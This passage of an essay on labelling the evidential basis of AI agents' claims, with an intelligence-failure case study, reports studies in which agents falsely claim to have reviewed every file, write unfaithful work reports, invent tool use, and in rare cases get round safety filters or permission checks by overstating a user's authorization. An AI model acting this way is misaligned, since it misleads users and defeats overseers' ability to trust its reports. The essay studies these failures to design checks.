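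Curveball had told the story to German intelligence officers, who would not let the Americans question him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated about 100 reports of his claims in 2000 and 2001. The commission found that the agency made no attempt to establish whether he was truthful. His reliability should have been graded F under the Admiralty code.

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons that stated as fact that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents. Nearly all the evidence for this came from Curveball. Other sources seemed to confirm it, but the DIA had concluded in May 2002 that one of them, an Iraqi defector, was a fabricator, and had issued a notice saying so. The assessment still included the defector's claims, and Powell used them too.

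People who knew more about Curveball had doubts about him. The only American official who had met him before the war, during a medical examination in 2000, thought he might have a drinking problem. In the fall of 2002, a German intelligence officer warned a CIA division chief that Curveball was unstable and might be a fabricator. Some CIA officers then argued against relying on him, but the agency's weapons analysts defended him, partly because his technical details were plausible. Shortly before the speech, a CIA station abroad cabled that the Germans could not verify his information.

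None of this reached Powell. The division chief recalled warning CIA director George Tenet by telephone the night before the speech, but Tenet did not remember it. The CIA itself questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports two months later. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied.

A report from a source of unknown reliability was eventually treated as a fact confirmed by several witnesses, although it had only been repeated. People had expressed doubts in conversations, emails and cables, but those doubts were not passed on with the claim.

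It is less clear that a better label would have changed the decision to go to war, because a label can only influence a decision that still depends on the claim. When the official who had met Curveball objected to using him in the speech, a CIA superior replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had or hadn't said.

### Whether stated uncertainty changes decisions

Experiments suggest that labels influence people who have not yet made up their minds. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) asked national security professionals to evaluate hypothetical risky actions, with the uncertainties given to some in words and to others in numbers. Those who read numbers were less willing to support the risky action and more willing to gather further information first. Many officials had feared the opposite, that numbers would make decision-makers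 overconfident.

When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate to begin with. An agent that writes its own probability and then acts on it would be both estimator and reader, so the caution that numbers produce in readers might not carry over to it.

"Confidence" can also mean several things at once. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) divides it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate might change with new information. In the paper's experiment, each of these affected how national security professionals evaluated a decision. The choices were hypothetical, so the results are better evidence that people understand the distinctions than that officials would use them under pressure.

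The most useful of these for an agent is probably how much an estimate might change, because that shows whether another lookup is worthwhile before the agent acts.

### What this means for agents' labels

Unlike the Admiralty code, the five labels for agents' claims do not grade the reliability of a source. "Reported" describes only how a claim arrived, so a statement in Railway's own documentation and a stray comment in an old script would both get that label, and a gate that checked only the label would treat them alike. A second mark for the source would fix this, as long as the content keeps its own mark, because good documentation can be out of date and a lookup may confirm what the old comment said.

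When an agent writes both marks, the second may add no information to the first. If agents behave like the officers in the 1968 exercise, most claims will get the equivalent of B2. Developers can check for this by counting how often the two marks match on test cases where they should differ, such as when a reliable tool returns a stale result. They could also avoid part of the problem by having software set the source mark from a fixed list of tools and documents, so that the agent judges only the content.

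Caveats are most likely to disappear in summaries, and agents constantly write summaries for users, for other agents and for their own later steps. A sentence like "the volume is staging-only" is shorter than one that includes the source, and just as easy to act on. The label therefore has to be attached to the claim as data that agents cannot drop when they summarize.

The record should also identify the claim's original source, so that a gate can count how many independent sources support a claim. Three agents repeating one comment count as one source. If that comment turns out to be wrong, the software can find and downgrade every claim that relied on it. The agencies failed to do this after the DIA declared the Iraqi defector a fabricator.

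## Choosing the labels and defining them so they can be checked

A gate can rely on a label only if someone other than the agent can tell when the label is wrong. "Well supported" is a poor label because two honest reviewers could read the same session and disagree about whether it applies. "A tool result shows this" is better because a reviewer or a program can look for the tool result.

The table defines each of the five labels and gives a test for it. The reviewer who applies the test has the log of what the agent read and did, and knows how the agent's tools work.

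| Label | Definition | Test | Borderline case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | A tool result or document that the agent read shows the claim directly, about the same thing | The reviewer can point to an output that leaves no room for the claim to be false, provided the output is correct | A search returns one reservation, and the agent concludes that only one exists |
| Reported | A person, document or other agent asserts it, and nobody has checked | The reviewer can find who asserted it and finds no later check | A message with a valid digital signature |
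| Inferred | The agent derived it from other claims | The reviewer can list the premises and repeat the step | A total that the agent added up from two observed amounts |
| Correlational | The only support is that two things occurred together | The reviewer finds the two together, but no comparison in which somebody changed one of them | An error that stopped after one restart |
| Assumed | The agent relied on it without support | The reviewer searches the log and finds no support | A fact that the model learned in training |

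A claim in a signed message is still only reported. In *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark for online shops that deal with AI agents, a merchant's signature on an offer counts as proof that the merchant made the offer, but not that the offer is accurate. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) has the same rule for an agent's memory, where an authenticated message can support a report but never an observation. The same is true of documents. An agent that reads "this volume is staging-only" in a project's notes has observed the sentence, but the volume's status is only reported.

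The same caution applies to the agent's own saved notes. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory software that rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated fact. The agent then acted on it and granted access that nobody had authorized. A claim retrieved from memory should keep the label it had when it was stored, so that a remark isn't later treated as an observation.

The total is inferred, even if a calculator did the sum, because its accuracy depends on the two amounts. The claim about the restart stays correlational because errors often stop without help, and a single restart gives the reviewer nothing to compare it with. Facts from training count as assumed, although most of them are probably right. A model may correctly state a database's default port, but nothing in the log shows where the number came from, and this server may use a different one. Assumed is also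 the default label for any claim that passes none of the other tests.

### The right thing at the right time

In an example from *From Evidence to Action*, a shop has charged a customer twice and an agent has to refund the second charge, C2. The agent must first establish that C2 is a duplicate, that it is eligible for a refund, and how much it was. The agent looks up the first charge, C1, finds that it was $49.99, and refunds that amount on C2. The refund may succeed and the amount may be correct, but the agent never observed the amount of C2, so it couldn't know that the two amounts matched.

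The test for "observed" therefore has to compare identifiers as well as values. Software can often do this by checking that the ID in the claim matches the one in the tool result. Citations need a similar check because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, a source can be relevant to a claim without supporting it.

Claims that something is unique or absent are harder to verify. A search that returns only the first match can't show that only one reservation fits a name, because it gives the same kind of output when there are two. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested three recent models with such a search when two records matched. The tool's description did not mention that it returned only the first match, and the models went ahead in 93% to 100% of runs. When the search also gave the number of matches, they never did. An agent that trusts a misleading description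 will label the claim "observed" in good faith, so the reviewer needs to know what the tool actually does.

"Observed" means that the agent saw the output, not that the output is true. A sensor can break, and a dashboard can show last week's data. If the label meant "true", a reviewer would have to establish the answer independently to check it, so the label would save no work. As defined here, an agent can correctly label a false claim "observed", and the fault lies with the tool. He and Yu similarly distinguish support from truth, and add that an unsupported claim may still be true.

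An observation also needs a time stamp because it can go out of date, like the Covid antibody trials. "The folder was empty at 2:02" stays true, but saying "the folder is empty" at 3:00 also relies on the premise that nobody has added a file since. That premise is an assumption unless something guarantees it, such as a lock on the folder.

A claim may need more than one time stamp. In a cloud-computing task in *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026), the agent has to know the status of the latest backup, the age of the last successful one and the maximum age that the rules permit. A tool could correctly report the age of the last successful backup from a page that was itself hours out of date. The memory system in *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) handles this by storing when something happened separately from when somebody mentioned it. A gate can then require more recent observations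 for facts that change quickly than for facts that don't.

### Correlation and intervention

The label "correlational" limits what an agent may do with a claim, whereas the other four labels describe where the claim came from. A correlation can justify a forecast without justifying an intervention, which changes one thing in order to change another.

Suppose an agent looks after a website that sometimes sets off alarms. Traffic surges fill 20% of hours. Alarms sound in 90% of surge hours and 5% of other hours. A cache job, which stores copies of popular pages, runs in 90% of surge hours and 10% of other hours, and has no effect on alarms. Over 1,000 hours, the expected counts are:

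| | Job running | Job not running | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge hours | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other hours | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Alarms in surge hours | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Alarms in other hours | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Share of hours with an alarm | 166 of 260 (64%) | 54 of 740 (7%) | 220 of 1,000 (22%) |

The job predicts alarms well. If the agent sees the job running, it can warn the engineer on duty that an alarm is more likely than not, without knowing why.

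Suppose the agent stops the job for good, expecting the alarm rate to fall from 22% to 7%. The surges continue as before, so the 200 surge hours still produce 180 alarms, the other 800 still produce 40, and the rate stays at 22%. The rate was only 7% in hours without the job because most of those hours had no surge.

An agent with only the counts of jobs and alarms could not have predicted this result. It could be sure that the 54 alarms in hours without the job would remain. In the other 260 hours, stopping the job could leave anything from no alarms to an alarm every hour. The new rate could be anywhere from 5.4% to 31.4%, a range that includes both a big improvement and a setback. Chang and Chang (2026) point out in *TRACE* that agents can't narrow such a range by debate alone, however long they continue. They need new evidence or a further assumption.

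The agent could get evidence by stopping the job in randomly chosen hours and comparing the alarm rates. *Before Agents Decide* calls this kind of action probing, and notes that longer reasoning can't replace an intervention that nobody has tried. If the agent has traffic records, it could instead compare surge hours when the job ran with surge hours when it didn't, and would find a 90% alarm rate in both. This is safer than experimenting on a live website, but it assumes that nothing besides surges affects both the job and the alarms.

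Chang and Chang propose a record format that sorts causal claims into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl: association (what occurs together), intervention (what would happen if somebody acted) and counterfactual (what would have happened otherwise). They also list questions to ask when inferring a cause from a correlation: whether the correlation is real, whether a third factor could produce both things, whether the causation could run the other way, whether there is a plausible mechanism, and whether the relation would survive an intervention. A reviewer could use these questions to test a "correlational" label, regardless of how well models tell correlation from cause. The paper works through examples but does not measure whether the format improves decisions.

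### One label or two

The cache job also shows why a single label can lose information. The agent might have counted the alarms itself, read the figures in an engineer's report or worked them out from other data. In each case the claim "the job causes the alarms" would get the label "correlational", which would not show how the agent got the figures.

The solution is to use two fields. The first records the source of the claim: observed, reported, inferred or assumed. The second applies only to claims about causes, and records whether the evidence is that two things occurred together or that somebody changed something and compared the results. Limiting the second field to causal claims should also help prevent the problem Army officers had with the Admiralty code, where one half usually repeated the other. If a system has room for only one label, "correlational" should take priority over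 the source label whenever the action depends on a cause, because a gate that received only "observed" might let the agent stop the job.

A gate can also have too many labels. *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* advises labeling claims only where the level of evidence matters, and the same principle can settle how many labels a gate needs. Two labels can be merged if no action would be allowed under one and blocked under the other. By this standard "reported" and "assumed" should stay separate, because a user's request can authorize a deletion but an agent's assumption about what the user wants can't.

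Fewer labels are easier to apply, but very simple schemes miss unsafe statements. He and Yu wrote 24 test cases for their scheme, which has nine categories and separate flags for stale, conflicting and withheld information. It let none of the 19 unsafe statements through without a caveat, while a simpler rule based on source tags let through 18. Because He and Yu wrote the cases themselves and applied both schemes by rule, without a language model, the result shows what the extra fields can express, not how well an agent would fill them in.

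Another option is to replace labels with probabilities. They are easier to combine, and a gate could weigh them against the harm a mistake would do. However, a reviewer can't check the figure on a single claim. If an agent gives a claim a 90% chance of being true and the claim turns out false, the agent may still have been right to say 90%. Checking calibration takes many claims with known answers.

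Many of the numbers in current systems are not really probabilities. *Belief Memory* (2026) has a language model attach a field called "prob" to each conclusion it stores, but the paper describes these values as confidence scores for ranking and updating. Raja (2026), in *Grading the Narrators*, prefers a few ordered grades, with error rates added only where there is data to calibrate them. This seems right for a gate too. The label can control the action, and a probability can supplement it when the agent has a track record on similar claims.

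### Knowledization and other schemes

The most elaborate published scheme is in *Knowledization* (Jiao, Ho and colleagues, 2026), which deals mainly with sensor data. The first step is to ask whether a given instrument could ever establish a given claim. Two states of the world are equivalent if the instrument would produce the same readings, with the same probabilities, in both. A claim is *admissible* if its truth never differs between equivalent states.

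For example, a noisy sensor that measures the square of a number can't distinguish 3 from −3, so it can support claims about the number's size but never about its sign. The search that returns only the first match has a similar defect. If its results would otherwise be the same whether there were one reservation or two, the claim "only one reservation exists" is inadmissible, whatever the search returns.

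Jiao and colleagues then keep separate records of how strongly the current reading supports the claim, how strongly other material such as a stored map supports it, which source deserves the credit, and how the data was processed. The outcome is one of three:

- Certified: the claim is admissible, the reading supports it strongly enough, and any required checks on the source pass.
- Rejected: the claim is inadmissible. It may still be true, but this instrument can't establish it.
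- Unresolved: anything else.

Certified claims enter a registry called K, for knowledge. Claims with enough support from other material can enter a second registry called I, for inference. An agent could use the second registry to decide what to look up next.

The scheme worked as intended on artificial data where the researchers knew the truth. When they removed two of a simulated sensor's three directions, the number of admissible claim types fell from 12 to 3, and K shrank from 1,381 claims to 271. Both returned to their original values when the researchers restored the directions. Supporting evidence from other sources raised the system's belief in claims without changing which ones it certified. Confidence was a poor substitute for these checks, because in 1,854 of 6,000 records the system was highly confident of a claim that the reading did not sufficiently support.

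The results were much worse in realistic settings. In a test on 40 simulated houses, the system certified nothing, because errors in proposing claims and identifying objects accumulated before certification. A rule tested on driving data treated a claim as eligible if laser range data was available at that moment. It selected slightly more false claims than confidence alone did. The rule established that the laser was working, but not that it had measured the object in question. Using charge C1 to support a claim about C2 is the same mistake. This problem is easier for agents that work with databases, because records usually have IDs.

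The other schemes divide claims differently. *PAGR* (2026), a framework for systems that retrieve documents for language models, has only three categories and requires a formal derivation for claims in the middle one.

| Scheme | Categories | Main difference from the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| *Label Speculation as Inferred or Unknown* | Observed, inferred, assumed, unknown | No separate label for reports or correlations |
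| *PAGR* | Base, derived, hypothesis | A model's inference is a hypothesis unless formal rules prove it |
| He and Yu | Nine roles, including observed event, attributed report and hypothesis | Separates strict calculations from looser interpretations |
| Latimer and colleagues | World, experience, opinion, observation | An "observation" is a summary that the system wrote |
| Chang and Chang | Association, intervention, counterfactual | Covers what a causal claim licenses, with its source in another field |
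| Jiao and colleagues | Certified, rejected, unresolved | Checks first whether the instrument could establish the claim |

The word "observation" has different meanings in different systems, which can cause errors when two of them are connected. Latimer and colleagues use it for a profile built from several stored facts, which would be "inferred" under the five labels. A program that matched labels by name would wrongly label all such profiles as observations.

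### Labels for derived claims

A conclusion is no stronger than the weakest premise it depends on. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory system for agents, applies this rule whenever an agent makes new memory from old. The new memory gets the lowest authority among its inputs, and only the owner can raise it. A summary of an untrusted web page therefore stays untrusted, however carefully the agent wrote it. Raja takes a similar rule from the study of hadith, in which Muslim scholars graded a saying attributed to the Prophet Muhammad by the weakest narrator in the chain that passed it down.

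Even if the PocketOS agent had observed the volume's ID in a staging file, the scope claim would have needed a second premise, that only staging uses the volumes named in such files. The agent would have assumed that premise, so a gate should treat the conclusion as assumed. The label "inferred" is not enough by itself, because it covers conclusions from both observations and guesses. It needs to come with the weakest label among the premises.

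Some labels have no natural order. It isn't obvious whether an engineer's unchecked report is weaker than a correlation in the logs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* deliberately leaves two of its evidence classes, a witness's signature and an external receipt, unranked against each other. When a conclusion depends on premises whose labels can't be ranked, the record should keep both labels, and the gate should require each to be good enough for the action.

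A conclusion can also be less well supported than any of its premises. Suppose it needs five premises, each with a 98% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. If they are not, the chance is still between 90% and 98%. With twenty independent premises, each 98% likely, it falls to about 67%. If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true for some other reason, but the argument would not have shown it.

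A rule that only takes the lowest label misses this, since it gives a conclusion from twenty observations the same label as a conclusion from one. A gate could compensate by limiting how many uncertain premises a risky action may depend on. The reasoning step can also be faulty. Raja allows any step in which a model writes new text to lower the grade, because the model may follow its training instead of its source.

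The weakest-premise rule applies when a conclusion needs several premises together. If two lines of evidence from different original sources each support the conclusion, a flaw in one leaves the other intact. He and Yu therefore still count a claim as supported as long as one complete line of evidence holds.

In *PAGR*, only new evidence or a valid derivation can promote a hypothesis. An agent can't raise a claim's label by repeating the claim or expressing more confidence in it.

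## How accurately models label their own claims

An agent that labels its own claims can mistake where a claim came from, or identify the source correctly but overstate what it shows. Researchers have rarely asked agents to write labels like the five above, but they have tested many of the abilities those labels require.

### Telling its own words from supplied ones

In psychology, "reality monitoring" is the ability to tell whether a memory comes from perception or imagination. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a test of this ability for language models. The model is given a series of word pairs. Some pairs are complete, and the model copies the second word. In others the second word is missing, and the model generates one. The model must then label each second word as supplied or generated.

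The researchers ran the test on six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. When they asked about each word immediately, every model recognized its own words every time. Llama 3.3 correctly identified at least 94% of supplied words, while the smallest Gemma model identified only 48% in one version of the test.

In a second experiment, the models completed a block of pairs before answering questions about them. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of the supplied words but only 38% of the words they had made up, crediting the rest to somebody else.

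These averages reflect bias more than memory. A model that always answered "supplied" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own words. Most of the models could barely tell the two apart, and only Llama 3.3 did so well. One Gemma variant got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 sessions. Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both averages to about 57%, but it led one Gemma model to systematically reverse its answers.

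When a gate relies on an agent's labels, the dangerous mistake is for the agent to attribute its own guess to a source. An assumed claim is then labeled "reported" or even "observed", and the gate may allow a deletion based on it. If the agent instead mistakes a supplied statement for its own guess, the label is too weak and the agent may have to do an unnecessary lookup.

The study tested models on word pairs, which are very different from an agent's work, where tool results arrive in a distinctive format. The researchers also left the context length (how much text a model can read at once) at the software's default, so in the longer sessions some models may have been judging words that were no longer in their context. The study included no frontier models.

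In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on a related question. They inserted or replaced text on the model's side of a conversation and asked the model whether it had written that text. In a test about everyday preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its usual answer, and it never denied writing text that it had written. Stronger prompting raised detection to 95% in one condition. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 performed best of 14 models. Given one original and one replaced message, it would rate the replaced one as more suspicious about 80% of the time.

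The models often relied on superficial cues such as writing style and hidden formatting marks. Some were more likely to label a coding session as their own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 labeled almost every coding session as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier study, where models picked whichever answer seemed best, regardless of who had written it.

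When asked only to continue a conversation, the models almost never mentioned that part of it had been replaced. A frontier model may therefore be able to detect that a note in its history isn't its own, but it is unlikely to report it unless asked.

### Claims about what the agent did

Models have claimed to use tools when they hadn't, even though a claim like "I ran the tests" should be easy to label correctly because the tool calls are in the text the model is reading. In 2025, Chowdhury and colleagues at the research lab Transluce described a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code but claimed to have run it for users, once saying it had used a laptop.

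*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' claims to have read all the files, which are just as easy to check. The researchers gave twelve models collections of documents or code to review, each small enough to read in full, and asked the models to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool result. Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

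Missing a file is a failure of diligence, but the agents also misreported it. In 53% of the incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. In another 27% it did not mention the gap, and in only 20% did it admit to one. The pattern varied between models:

| Model | Incomplete reviews out of 100 | Falsely claimed full coverage | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
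|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 | 1 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 34 | 22 | 3 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 | 54 | 20 |

Grok usually made no claim about coverage, so a gate that treats a missing claim as assumed would have caught most of its incomplete reviews. Fable 5 usually made a false claim, which a gate that trusted self-labels would have accepted. More capable models in the same family did not report incomplete work more accurately.

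Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but anyone reading their reports would have known to look again.

Smyth and colleagues chose long, demanding reviews because simpler ones did not reliably produce this behavior, so the rates are probably higher than in everyday use. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a more typical figure. In a random sample of 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers, 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim about the work.

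Yang and colleagues also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after a user objected. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, 13% misdescribed an observation, and 8% credited evidence to the wrong source, object or version. The collection excludes mistakes that no user noticed, so the true proportions may differ.

Many of these claims had some factual basis. Two agents, for example, had real tool results, but the results did not show what the agents claimed. One agent pushed a fix and reported that the live website was "deployed and healthy", but the health check had passed for the previous version, and the new one had not started. The other ran a code checker, filtered its output down to a line with the number of files checked, and reported "All clean", although the code had a formatting error.

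An agent may also leave out something it noticed earlier. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) covers projects that contain a file with the same name as a software library, so that the computer runs the file instead of the library. In 62 runs where this happened, the agents expressed awareness of a risk 46 times but mentioned the security issue in their final reports only 13 times. One agent reported that the file had never run, although the audit log recorded 19 executions. A label written during the work might have preserved information that was missing from the final report.

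None of this shows that the agents were lying. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) points out that a log can prove a report false, but calling the report dishonest also requires evidence of what the agent judged to be true at the time. A gate can work without that evidence, because a false label is equally dangerous whether or not the agent was lying.

### What developers report about newer models

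In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview made things up much less often than Opus 4.6. Earlier Claude models often made up tool calls and results as if a program had run, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview. When prompts called for a capability the model lacked, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. When prompts referred to a missing attachment or left a blank unfilled, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 93.8% of the time.

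The next generation seems to have improved again. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites Anthropic's figures for dishonest summaries of coding work, which were 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs or falsely claim to have completed a task.

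However, Fable 5 also falsely claimed full coverage in 39 of 100 reviews, so a low rate of false claims on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of 886 internal sessions, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

### Reports and assumptions

Agents often delegate parts of a task to subagents, which are other agents that report back to them. A subagent's claim is only "reported" unless the main agent checks it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When they required six models to delegate, reviews covered every file more often. But depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete either claimed full coverage or didn't mention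 the gap.

An agent may also learn of a user's permission secondhand. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization that it can't verify. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Such incidents made up less than 0.01% of the activity that Anthropic monitored. But a false claim of permission could get an action approved, so software should look for the user's permission in the user's own messages.

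Assumptions are the hardest claims to test, because an agent may act on one without writing it down. The missing-attachment prompts come close to testing them, since a model that describes a file nobody attached is treating an assumption as an observation. Mythos Preview's 93.8% on these prompts is encouraging, but the missing file is obvious, whereas nothing in the PocketOS task indicated that information about the volume was missing.

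Once an agent has written down a false claim, it may rely on that claim over its own records. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, had two small open models move files while the files' locks changed. The agents had to work out from their history which files were locked. When the researchers gave an agent reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different, it followed that reasoning even though its own history contradicted it.

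Reasoning reduced the number of forbidden moves, and most of the reduction came from reasoning written just before each action. Notes from earlier steps helped less, because an agent that did not reason again mostly failed to react when a later event made a note wrong. This suggests asking for labels immediately before a consequential action instead of reusing labels written at the start of the task.

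### Inferences and causes

An agent can know that it inferred a claim and still have inferred it badly. In 2025, Mitchener and colleagues had independent scientists check 102 statements from reports by Kosmos, an AI system that analyzes data, reads scientific papers and writes up the results. The scientists judged 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis to be accurate and 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that synthesized or interpreted other findings.

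Part of this drop is expected, since errors in the premises add up. If a synthesis needed one statement of each kind, with independent errors, both would be right about 70% of the time (0.855 × 0.821). The remaining gap suggests that Kosmos also made mistakes in its reasoning. But the percentages correspond to only 19 synthesis statements, 11 of them accurate, so it could be due to chance.

Knowing only that a statement was a synthesis would still have given a reader good reason to check it first. The label "inferred" can therefore be useful even when the agent can't tell which of its inferences are wrong.

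Labeling causal claims accurately also requires recognizing when a correlation is not enough to support them. Jin and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each problem describes which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models did little better than guessing. Training on such problems helped, but performance fell when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

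Current models are far better at formal reasoning and would probably do well on such puzzles. But an agent that can solve them when asked may still overstate the evidence for a cause when it is trying to finish a job. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims, and 25 of them presented a cause as established when the evidence did not show it.

In one case, a program was playing no sound. The main agent delegated an assessment, which suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream that "doesn't carry audio data". Nobody had tested that component separately. A later workaround restored the sound, but it bypassed several components at once, so it didn't show which one was at fault.

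In the audio case, someone had made a change and seen a result, which is normally better evidence than a correlation. But that result didn't support the agent's specific claim about the cause. To justify a causal label, an agent should have to state what changed between the cases it compares, what stayed the same, and what happened in each. The audio agent could not have done this for the component it blamed.

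### What stated confidence is worth

A gate could also use the agent's stated confidence. One measure of how useful that confidence is is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that correct answers always get higher confidence than incorrect ones, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

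Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, tested how well four open models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and found AUCs of 0.28 to 0.36. The models came from the OLMo-3, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Half of the 200 questions in the main test set had known answers, and the rest had none, for example because they asked about people, diseases or papers that don't exist. At an AUC of 0.28, a wrong answer gets higher confidence than a right one in 72% of pairs, so a gate that let through the most confident claims would do worse than one that chose at random.

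Mason and Anand suggest that this happens because training rewards fluent text. A model can easily invent a plausible syndrome, while recalling an obscure fact involves less familiar material. This explanation may be right, but the AUCs alone don't establish the cause.

Ranjan and colleagues also found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Overall, models' confidence in the delayed test did not depend on whether they had identified a word's source correctly. With feedback, Llama 3.3 became better at identifying sources in the shorter sessions, but the AUC of its confidence fell to 0.34.

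Calibration measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, while AUC measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUC is 0.5, the same as chance. A model that assigns 99% to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones has a perfect AUC, but if half of its answers are wrong, it is very badly calibrated. A gate that allows an action above a fixed confidence level needs a model that is good on both measures.

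Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Smaller models may be less well calibrated on harder reasoning. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, reports that when the open model Qwen3-8B rated its own answers on two sets of multi-step problems, its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 17 percentage points.

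The results for Mythos Preview show that frontier models have become better at recognizing when they can't answer. The test prompts resemble Mason and Anand's unanswerable questions more closely than multiple-choice tests do, so the results are a reason to doubt that frontier models share the inverted confidence of small models. But the prompts measure whether a model declines to invent something, and a model can do that well without assigning accurate probabilities to the answers it does give.

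These findings conflict less than they appear to. In a multiple-choice test, the right answer is always among the options. Mason and Anand tested four models with only 4 to 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and half of their questions had no right answer. An agent's assumptions can resemble either kind of question. Its confidence about a common programming command may be well founded because the command appeared many times in its training data, but it has no such basis for confidence about which environments use a particular storage volume unless it has checked.

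A confidence threshold may need resetting when the model changes. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Developers would also need to measure confidence for different kinds of step. Mao observes that no existing work tracks how agents' confidence varies by type of action, so a "90%" after a database lookup might not mean the same as a "90%" after a diagnosis.

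### Can text alone reveal a fabrication?

Mason and Anand also offer two proofs that the problem can't be solved by looking only at a model's text. Their example is the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion if the study exists and decline to answer if it doesn't.

Let *q* be the question and π(*r* | *q*) the probability that the model gives response *r*. Suppose an honest model may make a mistake with probability at most ε. It must then satisfy two conditions:

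- Where the study exists, π(correct answer | *q*) ≥ 1 − ε.
- Where it does not, π(decline | *q*) ≥ 1 − ε.

The model's only input is *q*, which is the same in both worlds, so its probabilities must be the same too. The two responses would then have a combined probability of at least 2(1 − ε), which is impossible if ε is less than 0.5 because the total would exceed 1.

This proof is correct, but it assumes that the model sees only the question. An agent that can search for Dr. Yamamoto's publications will see different results in the two worlds, so it can respond differently.

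Mason and Anand's other proof covers models that can retrieve documents. It assumes that a supervisor rewards the model during training but has limited resources for checking each answer. If those resources are too limited to check a plausible invention, the supervisor sees the same text whether the answer is grounded or not, and gives the same reward. Training then does not teach the model to behave differently in the two cases.

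How much this matters for labels depends on how much effort it takes to check a claim. Software can easily check a claim that a tool returned a certain value by searching the log, so the proof doesn't apply. The proof is more relevant to facts that the model learned in training, because no log entry shows where they came from. But it does not consider that the model might learn honest habits from answers the supervisor can check and carry them over to the rest.

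It also assumes that grounded and invented answers look identical to the supervisor. In Mason and Anand's own data they often differ, so the text provides a weak signal in practice. Invented answers tended to be longer, and length alone had an AUC of 0.63. Even the inverted confidence scores are informative, because anyone who knew they were inverted could reverse them and get AUCs of 0.64 to 0.72.

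The paper proposes looking at more than the text. As a model writes, it assigns probabilities to the possible next words, and entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. Entropy separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.757. Mason and Anand used it to choose 30% of the answers for checking, and replaced any invented answers they found with a refusal to answer. This raised accuracy from 75.8% to 90.2%. Choosing by length raised it to 87.6%, and choosing at random would have raised it to about 83%.

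Entropy can also be misleading, because the models invented citations so fluently that the fake ones looked more trustworthy than the real ones by this measure. Many providers of frontier models also don't give users the probabilities needed to calculate it. Mason and Anand also suggest storing with each claim, as data, a pointer to its source that software can check, which is more practical for agents.

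### Which self-labels to trust

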